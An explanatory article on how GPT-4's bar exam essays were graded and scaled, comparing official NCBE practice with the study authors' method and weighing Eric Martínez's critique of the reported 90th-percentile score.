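# How GPT-4's bar exam essays were graded, and the dispute over the score

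## What did OpenAI claim, and how are bar exam essays officially graded?

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a large language model (a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment), and reported that it had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam (UBE). The UBE is a two-day licensing test for lawyers that about forty US jurisdictions use. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists GPT-4's score as 298 out of 400, at the "~90th" percentile of test takers. The older model GPT-3.5 scored 213, at the "~10th".

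Half of the points on the UBE come from written answers, which people have to mark. The dispute over GPT-4's score is mostly about who marked its written answers, by what method, and how the marks compare with those of human examinees. It helps to know how official graders mark essays, because bar exam marks work differently from school marks.

OpenAI did not run the exam itself. In the acknowledgements, it thanks collaborators at Casetext, a legal software company, and CodeX, Stanford's center for legal informatics, naming Pablo Arredondo, Daniel Martin Katz, Michael Bommarito and Shang Gao. The four posted their own account the same month. The journal version, *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024), gives a total of 297, one point below OpenAI's figure.

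In an appendix on scoring, OpenAI cites the score distributions behind its percentiles for other exams, such as the SAT and the GRE, but gives no source for the bar exam percentile. For exams that test writing quality, OpenAI hired one or two contractors with experience of grading those particular essays. The appendix has only one sentence on the bar exam, which states that the collaborators ran it.

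### The exam

The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), a nonprofit, writes the UBE. The exam has three parts, which Katz and colleagues set out with their points and times:

| Part | Task | Time | Points | GPT-4's points in the journal version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multistate Bar Examination (MBE) | 200 multiple-choice questions | 6 hours | 200 | 157 |
| Multistate Essay Examination (MEE) | 6 essay questions | 3 hours | 120 | 84 |
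| Multistate Performance Test (MPT) | 2 practical tasks | 3 hours | 80 | 56 |

An MEE question is about a page long. It describes a situation and asks for a legal analysis, which the examinee has half an hour to write using law they already know. An MPT task supplies a file of facts and a small library of statutes and cases, which the examinee uses to draft a document a junior lawyer might write, such as a memo or a letter to opposing counsel. Together, the MEE and MPT make up the written score. GPT-4 received 140 out of 200 points.

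Jurisdictions generally set no minimum score for any single part, so a high MBE score can make up for weak essays. Each jurisdiction sets its own overall passing score. In the study's table, the most common is 270, and they range from 260, in Alabama and Minnesota among others, to 273 in Arizona, so a score of 298 passes everywhere.

NCBE has designed a replacement for the UBE, the NextGen bar exam, which has integrated question sets and performance tasks. Jurisdictions are to switch in stages, and *Breaking the Cycle* (Foster and Gutowski, 2026) gives 2026 to 2028 as the period when both exams are in use. GPT-4's essay questions came from the July 2022 UBE, so the UBE's grading practice is the relevant one.

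### One essay, from the question to the raw score

The July 2022 MEE included a question on evidence, one of the six essay questions that GPT-4 later answered. Work on grading the answers to that question began long before the exam. According to Gundersen (2016), then NCBE's director of test operations, a question and its grading materials take at least two years to prepare. The drafters of an essay question also write an analysis that covers every issue the question raises and how the law would resolve it. For an MPT task, the equivalent document is called a point sheet. Drafting committees then discuss and revise the question and its analysis, and this work quite often exposes a flaw in the question.

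The analysis is much more detailed than anything an examinee could write in thirty minutes. Olson (2019), who ran the MEE and MPT programs at NCBE, explains that the detail is for graders, who may rarely deal with the subject in their own practice. NCBE also needs real answers to see what a typical one looks like, so jurisdictions send some in as soon as the exam is over. An experienced member of the drafting committee reads at least 30 answers to the evidence question and writes one or two pages of grading guidelines. These contain a summary of the issues and suggestions for telling better answers from worse ones, and may also cover where examinees commonly struggle.

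On the Saturday after the exam, NCBE holds a grading workshop in Madison, Wisconsin, which graders can also follow by phone or as a recording. In a separate session for each question, graders silently read several real answers, mark them from 1 to 6 and then explain their marks, particularly any that are out of line with the rest. The discussion can change the grading guidelines, including how much each part of the question counts. Graders across the country receive the final version a day or so later.

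Graders in the examinee's own jurisdiction, not NCBE, mark the papers, and they do not know whose paper they are reading. They first calibrate by marking a common set of answers and resolving their differences until they are applying the same criteria. Olson recommends using at least 30 papers for this and pausing after every five or so to compare marks. In an earlier column, Gundersen (2015) described the same exercise in batches of ten and suggested keeping a benchmark paper for each point on the scale, so that graders can remind themselves of the standard after a break. The workshop cannot replace local calibration, because its sample answers come from all over the country and graders need to see the range of answers in their own jurisdiction.

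NCBE trains graders to mark relatively, by ranking answers against one another. On the 1 to 6 scale, a 6 goes to the best papers in the group, even if none of them covers every issue, and a 1 goes to the weakest, even if they contain some decent law. The written materials determine what earns credit, but how much credit a paper needs for a 5 depends on the other papers in the group. Graders also consider the quality of the writing and give partial credit for sound reasoning that reaches the wrong conclusion. They give a zero only for a blank page or an answer that does not respond to the question at all.

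Graders also have to use the whole scale. Olson illustrates why with two imaginary graders marking different questions. Grader A uses every mark from 1 to 6, while Grader B thinks everyone did about equally well and gives only 3s and 4s. One examinee gets a 6 from A and a 3 from B, and another gets a 1 from A and a 4 from B. The first examinee averages 4.5 and the second 2.5, so A has in effect decided their order alone, even though B preferred the second.

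Long grading sessions can also cause what Olson calls grader drift. A grader who is tired, or who has just read ten terrible papers, starts to mark differently without noticing. Olson recommends slipping papers from the calibration set back into the pile, with their earlier marks hidden, to check whether the grader gives them the same marks again.

### From the raw score to the scaled score

At this point the examinee has only a raw score, which doesn't yet show whether the answer was good enough, because the questions, examinees and graders change at every sitting. On the MBE, NCBE handles this by equating. It repeats some old multiple-choice questions in each new exam, compares how the new group and earlier groups did on them, and adjusts the scores so that a 135 means the same thing every year. It can't repeat essay questions because people would remember them, so it uses the MBE as an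 anchor instead. As Case (2020) explains, scaling gives the written scores in a jurisdiction the same mean and standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around the mean) as the same examinees' MBE scores.

The formula, which NCBE (2020) spelled out in a reply to critics in the New York State Bar Association, is:

**scaled score = MBE mean + MBE SD × (raw score − raw mean) / raw SD**

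The fraction measures how many standard deviations the examinee's raw score is from the average raw score. The rest of the formula converts this to a score the same number of standard deviations from the average MBE score. The means and standard deviations are for the whole group of examinees, so an individual's own MBE result counts no more than anyone else's. The State Bar of California's *Scaling Explained*, which describes a formula with the same five terms, states that an applicant's MBE score does not affect that applicant's written score.

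This example uses invented figures. Each MPT task carries twice the weight of an essay, so six essay marks and two doubled MPT marks can be added to give a total between 10 and 60. An examinee with a weighted average of 4.2 has a raw total of 42. If her jurisdiction has a raw mean of 36 and SD of 8, and an MBE mean of 140 and SD of 16, her scaled written score is 140 + 16 × (42 − 36) / 8, or 152. In a weaker group whose papers were also ranked correctly, the raw mean and SD could still be 36 and 8. If that group's MBE mean were 132, with the same SD of 16, her raw total of 42 would scale to 144, because she would be equally far above a lower average.

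The same arithmetic can also turn different raw scores into the same scaled score. In a hypothetical case from NCBE, two jurisdictions grade identical written answers. The one with stronger examinees (MBE mean 140) gives the answers a raw total of 22, and the one with weaker examinees (MBE mean 132) gives them 26. Both jurisdictions have a raw mean of 24 and the same standard deviations as above, so both totals scale to 136. NCBE concedes that nobody can really test this unless two such jurisdictions agree to grade the same papers.

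A raw mark therefore has a scaled value only relative to a particular group of examinees. This includes the marks Katz and colleagues gave GPT-4, which averaged 4.2 out of 6. It also means that no point on the 1 to 6 scale is a pass. Katz and colleagues write that a 4 or higher generally counts as passing, but Olson tells graders not to treat the line between 3 and 4 as the line between failing and passing. In the first invented group above, an examinee who averaged 3.5 would get a scaled score of 138, a little more than half of 270, the most common passing score. In the second group, the same average would give 130, a little less than half.

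### How much of this is compulsory

Some steps in official grading are rules and others are only advice, so grading can vary between jurisdictions. The rules come from the agreement that lets an examinee carry a UBE score from one state to another. *The UBE*, a 2011 article in NCBE's magazine, The Bar Examiner, lists them. Jurisdictions must follow the rubrics in NCBE's grading materials, so that each issue in a question has the same weight everywhere. They must also consider how well the examinee writes, and send the raw marks to NCBE, which does the weighting and scaling. They may not regrade anyone after the results are out. Some jurisdictions add their own checks. The Colorado Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel, for example, has several people proof the raw marks before they go to NCBE.

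Each jurisdiction decides much of the rest. It can mark from 1 to 6 or from 1 to 10 and have one or two graders read each paper, and its graders don't have to attend the workshop. The 30-paper calibration set and the hidden repeats are best practices, and even relative grading is only a recommendation. In a footnote, Gundersen acknowledges that some jurisdictions award points from the rubric regardless of how other examinees did, and doesn't object as long as they do so consistently and the scores spread out.

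Foster and Gutowski, who direct academic support programs at law schools, object to relative grading because a licensing exam is supposed to establish minimum competence, which does not depend on who else took the test. They argue that the same person would most likely score differently in Texas, where more than 3,000 people from many law schools take the exam each year, than in New Mexico, which has one law school and had 196 examinees in July 2024.

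NCBE responds that ranking is only one step, and that scaling corrects for the strength of the group. That answers much of the objection, but it assumes that a group that does better on multiple choice is better at essays to a matching degree. As evidence, NCBE offers the correlation between the two scores within each jurisdiction, which in July 2015 averaged 0.66 and ranged from 0.44 to 0.81. Those correlations are substantial, but they describe individuals within a jurisdiction and are only indirect evidence about differences between jurisdictions such as Texas and New Mexico.

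Scaling also doesn't remove disagreement between graders over a particular essay. "Grading is far from an exact science," NCBE writes in the same reply, and it accepts that some examinees, particularly those near the passing score, would pass with one grader and fail with another. It regards this as an unavoidable drawback of having essays on the exam.

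## How did the study's authors grade GPT-4's essays, and was the method sound?

Two of the study's four authors graded GPT-4's essays, outside the official grading process. Katz and colleagues do not name the two but describe them as a tenured law professor and an attorney licensed in multiple jurisdictions. Gundersen (2023), then president of NCBE, noted in *An NCBE Anniversary, NextGen Bar Exam Developments, and Thoughts on ChatGPT-4* that NCBE had no part in the study.

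### How GPT-4 answered the questions

Many state bars put the July 2022 essay questions and performance tasks on their websites. According to the journal version of the study, OpenAI checked the questions against GPT-4's training data and found that the data did not include them.

Each MEE question has several subquestions, which a human examinee reads together. The authors tried various prompts, settings and formats, and found that GPT-4 gave more detailed answers when it received one subquestion at a time. They therefore ran each subquestion separately, lightly rewording it as a complete sentence. For the MPT tasks, they moved the instructions to the end of the prompt, after the file and the library. They again asked for one thing at a time, so one task took four runs.

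Splitting up the questions probably raised GPT-4's marks. It ensured a full answer to every subquestion, whereas a human examinee can misjudge the time and skimp on the last one. The authors disclosed the change, and it didn't give GPT-4 any legal knowledge. But they chose the format because it produced more detailed answers, and human examinees get no such help.

### The marks

The two graders compared GPT-4's answers with representative good answers, which state bars publish after an exam. Real examinees wrote these, and according to the published description, they are neither average passing answers nor necessarily perfect ones. The graders debated and agreed on each mark. They also showed some of GPT-4's answers to outside peers, who rated them as highly as the graders had or higher. The table gives the graders' marks for GPT-4 and for ChatGPT, an earlier model. OpenAI lists ChatGPT's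 total of 213 under the name GPT-3.5.

| Question | GPT-4 (out of 6) | ChatGPT (out of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| MEE 1: evidence | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| MEE 2: contracts | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| MEE 3: corporations | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| MEE 4: trusts and estates | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| MEE 5: civil procedure | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| MEE 6: real property | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| MPT 1: memo on a marriage annulment | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| MPT 2: memo on criminal law and legal ethics | 4.1 | 2.5 |

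The decimals probably come from averaging, since the authors gave each subquestion its own mark.

GPT-4 did best on evidence. One subquestion was about expert testimony, which a federal rule allows only if it meets four conditions. GPT-4 identified all four and applied them to the facts. ChatGPT wrote a slightly longer answer, but it missed one of the conditions and discussed a rule that the question didn't call for.

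GPT-4's answers to the three lowest-scoring subquestions contained serious mistakes. It had trouble working out who should receive the assets of an invalid trust created by a will. In civil procedure, it misread the question and wrongly answered whether a federal court could still hear a case between citizens of different states after another party joined. In real property, it misclassified a future interest (a right to own property at a later date) and misapplied the Rule Against Perpetuities, which limits how long such rights can stay unsettled. Katz and colleagues point out that many law students also struggle with these topics, and that most people who pass the bar make errors in their essays.

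The authors had expected the MPT to be harder for GPT-4 than the essays, because examinees have to rely on the supplied materials even where these contradict real law. They were somewhat surprised by how well it did. In the annulment task, for example, GPT-4 correctly identified which of two fictional states' laws applied. It also correctly wrote that the court could annul the marriage but could not dispose of property in the other state.

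These details are good evidence that GPT-4's answers were better than ChatGPT's, by more than a full mark on every question except civil procedure. It is harder to place either model on the scale that graders use for human examinees, because that requires knowing what human answers at each mark look like.

### From 4.2 to 140 points

GPT-4's average mark was 4.2 on the essays and, after rounding, 4.2 on the performance tasks. The points in the study match a direct proportion:

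**MEE: 4.2 / 6 × 120 = 84 points**

**MPT: 4.2 / 6 × 80 = 56 points**

These add up to 140. The formula is inferred from the published tables, but it also reproduces ChatGPT's scores, since averages of 3.0 and 2.8 give 60 and 37 points.

Katz and colleagues write that they graded GPT-4 "in the manner in which a human test-taker would be". But they converted its marks to points by direct proportion, which, unlike the conversion for human test-takers, ignores how the other examinees did. In the scaling example above, an average of 4.2 converted to 152 points in the stronger of the two invented groups and 144 in the weaker one. In a group with an MBE mean of 140 and an average mark above 4.2, it would convert to less than 140. Using direct proportion could therefore have raised or lowered GPT-4's score. To find out which, the two graders would also have needed to mark a large set of human papers.

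### The multiple-choice score held up

In May 2023 Eric Martínez, a doctoral student at MIT with a law degree from Harvard, posted a critique of GPT-4's percentile and the grading of its essays. A revised version, *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, appeared in the journal Artificial Intelligence and Law in March 2024.

Martínez first reran the multiple-choice part. He bought the same official practice questions and used the same two prompts as Katz and colleagues, one of which asked GPT-4 to justify its answers. He also varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. He ran 50 trials, compared with 18 in the original study. GPT-4 got 75.6% of the questions right, compared with 75.7% originally, and neither the temperature nor the choice of prompt made a significant difference.

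He then tested the effect of larger changes to the prompt. With a bare request to answer the question, accuracy fell to 70.9%, or a scaled score of about 150. With a detailed prompt that included worked examples, it rose to 79.5%, or about 164. Prompting may also explain why OpenAI reported a total of 298 and Katz and colleagues 297. Katz and colleagues explain in a footnote to their preprint that they used the average MBE result, and that their best combination of prompt and settings would give 298 or higher.

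Martínez replicated only GPT-4's MBE score, which he could do because multiple-choice questions have an answer key. He examined how the authors had graded the essays but did not grade them again. Mark Sullivan's article in Fast Company Middle East, *Did OpenAI’s GPT-4 really pass the bar exam?*, was therefore wrong to say that Martínez had replicated the total of 297.

### Martínez's objections to the essay grading

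Martínez notes that Katz and colleagues report using no rubric, official or unofficial. They relied on good answers from Maryland, which does not reveal the marks those answers received. He argues that without knowing whether a sample answer got a 4 or a 6, a grader can't tell what mark a similar answer from GPT-4 deserves.

Katz and colleagues argued that relying on the state bars' good answers made a serious error less likely. Those answers do help with content, because they show which issues a successful examinee covered and in how much depth. They are much less useful for setting a scale. The authors did not have a benchmark paper for every mark. Their samples all came from the upper part of the scale, though they did not know exactly where, so they had no ordinary or weak papers to rank GPT-4's answers against. This is the most serious weakness in the grading, because a misplaced scale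 would shift all eight marks in the same direction. Under the authors' conversion, an error of one full mark on every answer would change the written score by 33 points.

Martínez also objects that the two graders report no training or experience in grading bar exams. He accepts that they were experts in legal reasoning, but doubts that they could have inferred the official standards without training. He overstates this objection by writing that official protocol mandates trained graders, when NCBE's grading workshop is voluntary. Still, graders who skip the workshop have the official materials and many local papers. The authors had neither, which is the main reason their lack of training matters.

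Martínez's remaining objection is that Katz and colleagues report neither blind marking nor formal calibration for their own grading. Official calibration practice is looser than he suggests, since the 30-paper set is only a recommendation. His point about blinding is stronger, because the authors had an interest in the result. Shang Gao and Pablo Arredondo worked at Casetext, which had launched CoCounsel, an AI legal assistant, two weeks before the preprint appeared. Ambrogi (2023) reported that Casetext had confirmed CoCounsel ran on GPT-4. Thomson Reuters bought the company that August for $650 million, according to e-Discovery Team's *Bar Battle of the Bots* (2025). The authors disclosed their affiliations, and there is no evidence that anyone inflated a mark, but blind marking would have removed the concern about bias.

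The authors respond that they debated every mark, leaned towards lower ones and had outside peers check their work. Debate can catch careless mistakes, but a mark that two people agree on doesn't show how far apart they were at first. The value of the outside check depends on how many peers there were, how many answers they read and what marks they gave, but the study's description of the check includes none of these details.

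### What changed in the journal version

The two versions of the paper also describe the outside check differently. In the March 2023 preprint, Katz and colleagues wrote that their peers had received "blinded samples" of GPT-4's answers and assessed them independently. In the journal version, published in April 2024, they changed this to "selected samples" and removed the word "independently". They do not explain the change. Martínez had quoted the preprint's wording and counted the blinded samples as a form of calibration, although he thought the peers, like the authors, would have lacked a rubric and training. If the samples were selected and not blinded, the check is weaker still, because the result could depend on which answers the authors picked.

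The journal version adds that the authors tried to be "somewhat conservative" in their marks and that they could not replicate NCBE's process. With the second statement, they concede much of Martínez's case. The preprint calls the essay marks "preliminary", but all eight marks and the total of 297 are the same in both versions. Either the authors were already grading conservatively in March 2023, or doing so later did not change any marks.

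According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), Katz and Bommarito had also stood by their conclusions and promised to clear up misunderstandings in the final version. They called their percentile conservative, partly because they had thrown out GPT-4's high essay scores. Neither version's account of the grading mentions discarded scores, so it isn't clear what they threw out or how much difference it made.

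The journal version's references include Martínez's preprint, but the main text contains no response to it. The reference numbering suggests that the citation is in a footnote near the total scores.

### Do other writing exams suggest that the marks were too high?

Martínez's objections make the essay marks uncertain but do not show that they were too high. An independent regrade could show whether they were, but no one appears to have published one. The authors have posted GPT-4's essay answers and the mark for each subquestion in an online repository, and they invite readers to judge for themselves. In NCBE's magazine, Oranje (2023), who directed NCBE's assessment programs, cited Martínez only in a footnote, as having questioned OpenAI's claim, and did not discuss the grading.

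Martínez offers indirect evidence, from OpenAI's results on other exams, that GPT-4's bar essay score may be too high. GPT-4 scored between the 14th and 44th percentiles on AP English Language and between the 8th and 22nd on AP English Literature, two exams that American high school students take for college credit. On the writing section of the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants, it scored at about the 54th percentile. It did no better than GPT-3.5 on any of the three, but its written score on the bar exam was 43 points higher than GPT-3.5's. OpenAI used contractors with relevant grading experience for exams like these, which supports his argument.

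But the English exams largely test analyzing texts and writing well, while a bar essay mostly rewards knowing the law and applying it to the facts. GPT-4's legal knowledge had clearly improved, since its accuracy on the MBE was 26.5 percentage points higher than ChatGPT's, and Martínez's own replication confirmed GPT-4's result. One would therefore expect its essays to be better. The percentiles also come from different groups of test-takers, from high school students to law graduates.

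The comparison with GPT-4's GRE essay is also much weaker when the bar exam essays are ranked separately, because the 90th percentile was for the whole exam. Martínez himself estimates that a written score of 140 was at about the 48th percentile among July examinees, close to the GRE essay's 54th. His evidence is a good reason to doubt that GPT-4 wrote like a top-10% examinee, but it gives little reason to think that 140 was too high.

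He disputes the score but has also drawn conclusions from it. The New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4’s Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* quotes him as saying that GPT-4 "particularly struggled on essay writing compared to practicing lawyers". That would follow if 140 were accurate or too high, but if the authors really did grade conservatively, the score could be too low.

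### Could grading errors overturn the pass?

The authors mainly defend their marks by arguing that any errors are unlikely to be large enough to change the conclusion that GPT-4 passed. This is easy to test because the MBE score of 157 is reliable and the rest is arithmetic. The last column of this table uses the authors' conversion.

| Passing score | Written points needed | Average mark needed |
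|---|---|---|
| 260 (lowest) | 103 | 3.1 |
| 270 (most common) | 113 | 3.4 |
| 273 (highest, Arizona) | 116 | 3.5 |

GPT-4's average mark was 4.2, so it would have failed in a state with a cutoff of 270 only if the graders had given every answer about 0.8 of a mark too much. If all eight answers had received 3.5, its lowest mark (in civil procedure), it would still have passed everywhere, though only just in Arizona. The pass doesn't depend on a favorable multiple-choice prompt either. With the MBE score of 150 that Martínez got from his barest prompt, GPT-4 would need an average written mark of 3.6 to reach 270.

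Graders without a fixed scale could be off by 0.8, but official scaling would probably leave even more room for error. In the stronger of the two invented groups, a written score of 113 is 1.7 standard deviations below the mean and requires an average mark of only about 2.3. In the weaker group, it requires about 2.7. In either group, GPT-4 would fail only if its essays were among the weakest. Martínez accepts this part of the defense, writing that the essay scores would have to be "wildly inaccurate" to undo the pass.

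The defense does not apply to the percentile, which is far more sensitive to small errors. Martínez considers the possibility that the written score was nine points too high. On the authors' conversion, an error of only 0.27 of a mark per answer would cause this, less than the difference between GPT-4's marks for trusts and civil procedure. Without those nine points, GPT-4 would still pass in every UBE jurisdiction, but he estimates that its essays would drop from about the 48th percentile of July examinees to the 31st.

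## Where did GPT-4's essays rank among human examinees?

Nobody has published a ranking of GPT-4's essays against a set of human essays. The percentiles are the share of examinees who scored below GPT-4, either looked up or estimated. For the same written score of 140, Martínez's estimates range from about the 15th to the 69th percentile, depending on the comparison group. Even the highest is well below the 90th percentile figure. That figure was for the whole exam, and GPT-4's multiple-choice score raised it considerably.

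### Where the 90th percentile came from

OpenAI gave no source for its percentile, but a footnote in the preprint of the Katz study gives a very similar one. As Martínez quotes it, Katz and colleagues used "a percentile chart from a recent exam administration" and found that GPT-4's total was "approaching the 90th percentile". The main text of the journal version gives no percentile for the total. OpenAI described its exam percentiles in general as conservative.

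According to Reuters, the percentile benchmark was the February 2019 Illinois bar exam. Illinois was unusual in publishing percentile charts, and it stopped when it adopted the UBE in July 2019. The chart therefore describes an earlier state exam that was similar but not identical to the UBE.

NCBE published no UBE percentiles, so test-preparation companies used the Illinois charts instead. JD Advising's guide *UBE Percentiles* said that the numbers "do not change drastically between administrations". It put a score of 260 at the 44th percentile, which matches the February 2019 chart, but on the July 2018 chart 260 is at the 27th. A tutor's blog post, *February 2019 MBE Percentiles* (2019), noted that an MBE score of 140 went from the 49th percentile in July 2018 to the 73rd in February 2019.

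A total score of 300 was at the 90th percentile on the February chart but the 70th on the July one, because many of the people who sit the exam in February failed it in July. Martínez cites Illinois, where 426 of the 710 examinees in February 2021 were repeaters. In February 2023, 35% of repeaters there passed, compared with 62% of first-time takers.

In May 2023 Martínez, Katz and Bommarito all agreed that the lack of official score distributions made any percentile uncertain. NCBE's magazine has since published national distributions, on a statistics page called The Bar Examiner's *The Uniform Bar Examination (UBE)*. They give the percentage of examinees in each ten-point band. If scores are spread evenly within each band, GPT-4's 298 would have ranked as follows:

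| Year | February examinees | July examinees |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 90th | 66th |
| 2024 | 89th | 62nd |
| 2025 | 90th | 60th |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from later versions of the same page. The national figures confirm both sides' calculations. GPT-4's total was at about the 90th percentile of February examinees, nationally as well as in Illinois, and Martínez's estimate of the 68th percentile for July was close to the official figure for 2023. A later paper on training smaller models for the bar exam, *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), attributes the inflated percentile partly to the use of Illinois data alone, but the national figures show that the month of the exam mattered far more than the state.

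Katz and Bommarito gave Reuters one other reason for calling their percentile conservative. They had used results from before the Covid-19 pandemic, and they cited anecdotal evidence that law students had learned less during it. If later examinees were weaker, GPT-4 should rank higher among them, but the national figures for 2023 show no sign of this. In any case, the argument does not address the difference between February and July.

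### Martínez's estimates

Martínez calculated separate percentiles for the essays (the MEE and MPT together), the MBE and the whole exam:

| Comparison group | Essays | MBE | Whole exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| February examinees, Illinois | 69th | 95th | 90th |
| July examinees, Illinois | 48th | 86th | 68th |
| First-time takers | 42nd | 79th | 62nd |
| First-time takers who passed | 15th | 69th | 45th |

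The first two rows come from the Illinois charts. The other two are estimates, because NCBE publishes no score distribution for first-time takers.

Martínez puts GPT-4's whole-exam rank among those who passed at the 45th percentile in his results section, but at the 48th in his abstract and discussion. The 45th fits the method in the journal version, and the 48th also appears in the preprint's abstract, so the 48th is probably left over from an earlier calculation.

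Martínez also ranks GPT-3.5 lower than OpenAI did, at about the 2nd percentile on the February chart and the 1st on the July chart, rather than about the 10th. The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was therefore still very large, from the 1st percentile to the 68th among July examinees, and Martínez calls it impressive.

### How he estimated the essay percentiles

Martínez assumed that first-time takers' essay scores follow a normal distribution, so he needed only a mean and a standard deviation. He used a mean of 143.8, which NCBE reports as first-time takers' average on the MBE, because scaling gives the written scores about the same mean and spread as the MBE scores. He took the standard deviation from NCBE's distribution of July MBE scores. He does not state its value, but his published percentiles fit one of about 17.7.

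GPT-4's 140 is slightly below the mean:

**(140 − 143.8) / 17.7 = −0.21**

On a normal curve, 41.5% of scores are lower than that, which gives the 42nd percentile.

To compare GPT-4 with people who passed, Martínez removed every essay score below 135, half of the most common passing score of 270. That eliminates the lowest 31% of first-time takers. The percentile among the rest is:

**(41.5 − 31.0) / (100 − 31.0) = 15%**

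The drop from the 42nd percentile to the 15th is steep because GPT-4's score of 140 is only five points above the cut. The cut removes most of the examinees GPT-4 had outscored.

Most of his assumptions make little difference to the result. For example, he gave first-time takers the same SD as all July examinees. About 23% of those examinees are repeaters, who score 16 points lower on the MBE on average, so the spread among first-time takers alone should be somewhat narrower. If the two groups have equal SDs, that SD is about 16.4, which moves GPT-4's essays only from the 42nd percentile to the 41st. Treating essay scores like MBE scores also seems reasonable. On the July Illinois chart, a score of 145 was at the 61st percentile on the MBE and the 59th on the essays.

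Martínez had no published standard deviation for the total exam score, so he worked backwards from the pass rate and passing score in New York, the state with the most examinees, and the national mean for first-time takers. Mixing state and national data could introduce some error. But an earlier version of his paper used Illinois data instead of New York's and put GPT-4 at the 63rd percentile, almost the same as the 62nd in the final paper.

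### People who passed with weak essays

The cut at 135 is harder to defend. An examinee doesn't need 135 on the essays to pass, since someone with 150 on the MBE can reach 270 with only 120. Martínez's method excludes such people from the comparison even though they passed, and it includes people who wrote good essays but failed because of the MBE. In a footnote, he calls the assumption behind the cut "implausible" but argues that an underestimate on one half of the exam would be matched by an overestimate on the other.

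A rough check, not in his paper, is to model MBE and essay scores together. The model assumes that each score has a mean of 143.8 and an SD of 17.7, and that the two follow a joint normal distribution, which allows for the fact that people who do well on one usually do well on the other. Everyone with a total of at least 270 counts as having passed, whatever their essay score.

The percentile depends on the correlation between the two scores. With a correlation of 0.66, the average NCBE reported within jurisdictions, an essay score of 140 is at about the 20th percentile of those who passed. A correlation of 0.87 gives the 17th percentile, and 0.6 gives the 21st.

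The errors do not cancel out in this model. GPT-4's MBE percentile among those who passed also rises, but only from the 69th to the 70th. Martínez's cut removes people only from the bottom of each ranking, so it lowers the percentile of everyone above it. The correction to the essay figure is modest, and if 140 is the right score, GPT-4's essays were still much weaker than those of most people who passed.

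### Was 140 the right score to rank?

All of these percentiles come from looking up 140 in a distribution of scaled scores, as if it were an official scaled score. But Katz and colleagues did not scale it against other examinees, so it is a different kind of number from the scores it is compared with.

The size of the possible error is easiest to see with another invented group. Suppose its MBE scores have the mean and SD from Martínez's estimates, and its written marks average 3.5, the middle of the 1 to 6 scale, with an SD of 0.6. If official graders also gave GPT-4 an average of 4.2, its scaled score would be:

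**143.8 + 17.7 × (4.2 − 3.5) / 0.6 = 164**

That would put GPT-4's essays at about the 88th percentile of the group. With its MBE score of 157, GPT-4's total would be 321, which was at about the 90th percentile even on the July Illinois chart. OpenAI's figure would have been about right for July examinees too, although its calculation was wrong.

If official graders had given GPT-4 a lower average mark of 3.4, its scaled score would have been about 141, almost the same as in the study. An average of 3.0 would have given about 129, or the 20th percentile. Each tenth of a mark is worth about three scaled points in this group because the human marks are close together.

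The example shows that the rank of GPT-4's essays depends on how official graders would have marked them and how the same graders would have marked human examinees, neither of which anyone measured. It does not show that the essays deserved 164.

Martínez considers only the possibility that the score was too high. He estimates that with nine fewer points, the essays would fall at the 31st percentile of July examinees, the 24th of first-time takers and below the 5th of licensed attorneys. The last figure cannot come directly from his cutoff of 135, because a score of 131 would be below everyone left in the group. The joint model with a correlation of 0.66 gives about the 4th percentile, so his estimate is reasonable. Scores are so close together in this part of the distribution that losing nine points out of 200 moves the essays from about the 20th percentile of those who passed to the 4th.

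### Which examinees make the best comparison?

July examinees are a reasonable group for general claims about people who take the bar exam, because a smaller share of them are repeaters than in February. First-time takers are better for comparing GPT-4 with new law graduates, because each person is counted only once. February examinees are a poor choice for either purpose, and OpenAI did not tell readers that the percentile it reported matched a February group.

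Martínez prefers to compare GPT-4 with people who passed when the aim is a comparison with lawyers. That is reasonable up to a point, because people who never pass do not normally become lawyers. But his group only approximates the profession. It consists of first-time takers who would reach 270, so it leaves out people who passed on a later attempt and those who qualified with a lower score in states such as New York, where 266 is enough. Its members had also just studied for the exam, so their scores may differ from those of experienced lawyers.

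Martínez also argues that high bar exam scores mean less than high scores on a test like the LSAT, the law school admission test. Law schools use LSAT scores to choose applicants, but someone who passes the bar exam gains little professionally from extra points. In a talk reported by the New York State Bar Association, he compared the bar exam to a military fitness test that requires a seven-minute mile. People who can already run that fast might not train to run faster, even if they could.

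Some examinees could probably have scored higher if they had a reason to, which is a good reason not to treat any of the percentiles, including Martínez's, as a measure of legal ability. Martínez gives the essays particular weight because writing is closer to a lawyer's daily work than answering multiple-choice questions. That makes the uncertainty about the score of 140 more important, since his conclusion that GPT-4 wrote worse than most lawyers depends on that score.

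### How the press and OpenAI responded

Several news reports on the reanalysis made errors. JD Journal stated that July usually has a higher percentage of retakers than February, which reverses the central point. Tech Brew's *Can GPT-4 do as well on the bar exam as OpenAI claims?* (April 2024) reported that Martínez had replicated "the 297 multiple-choice score", but 297 was the total for the whole exam and the multiple-choice score was 157.

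Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* said GPT-4 ranked in the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on essays among first-time takers, but Martínez's figures were for people who had passed. The story's web address, though not its current headline, also contains the words "it barely passed", but GPT-4 passed comfortably even by Martínez's account.

OpenAI has not defended the percentile in any of this coverage. It did not immediately respond to Reuters in May 2023 or to Fast Company Middle East in 2024, and it declined to comment to Tech Brew. When Live Science asked about the findings, a spokesperson referred the reporter to the appendix of the GPT-4 technical report. The appendix has only one sentence on the bar exam, and it does not mention the percentile.

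## Have later claims about AI and written examinations been graded any better?

In the better-documented cases, the grading has mostly been better. Since 2023, law professors have marked AI answers to their own exams, and an official committee in Poland has marked AI answers to an exam for adjudicators. Officials of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for high school students, have marked proofs by AI models. Unlike the two authors who marked GPT-4's essays, these graders had an established standard and experience applying it to human papers.

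| Exam and models | Who marked | Standard | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam essays, GPT-4 (2023) | Two of the study's authors | Good answers with unknown marks | Official score distributions |
| Maryland law school finals, o3 (2025) | Professors, on their own exams | The students' grading curve | Students who took the same exams |
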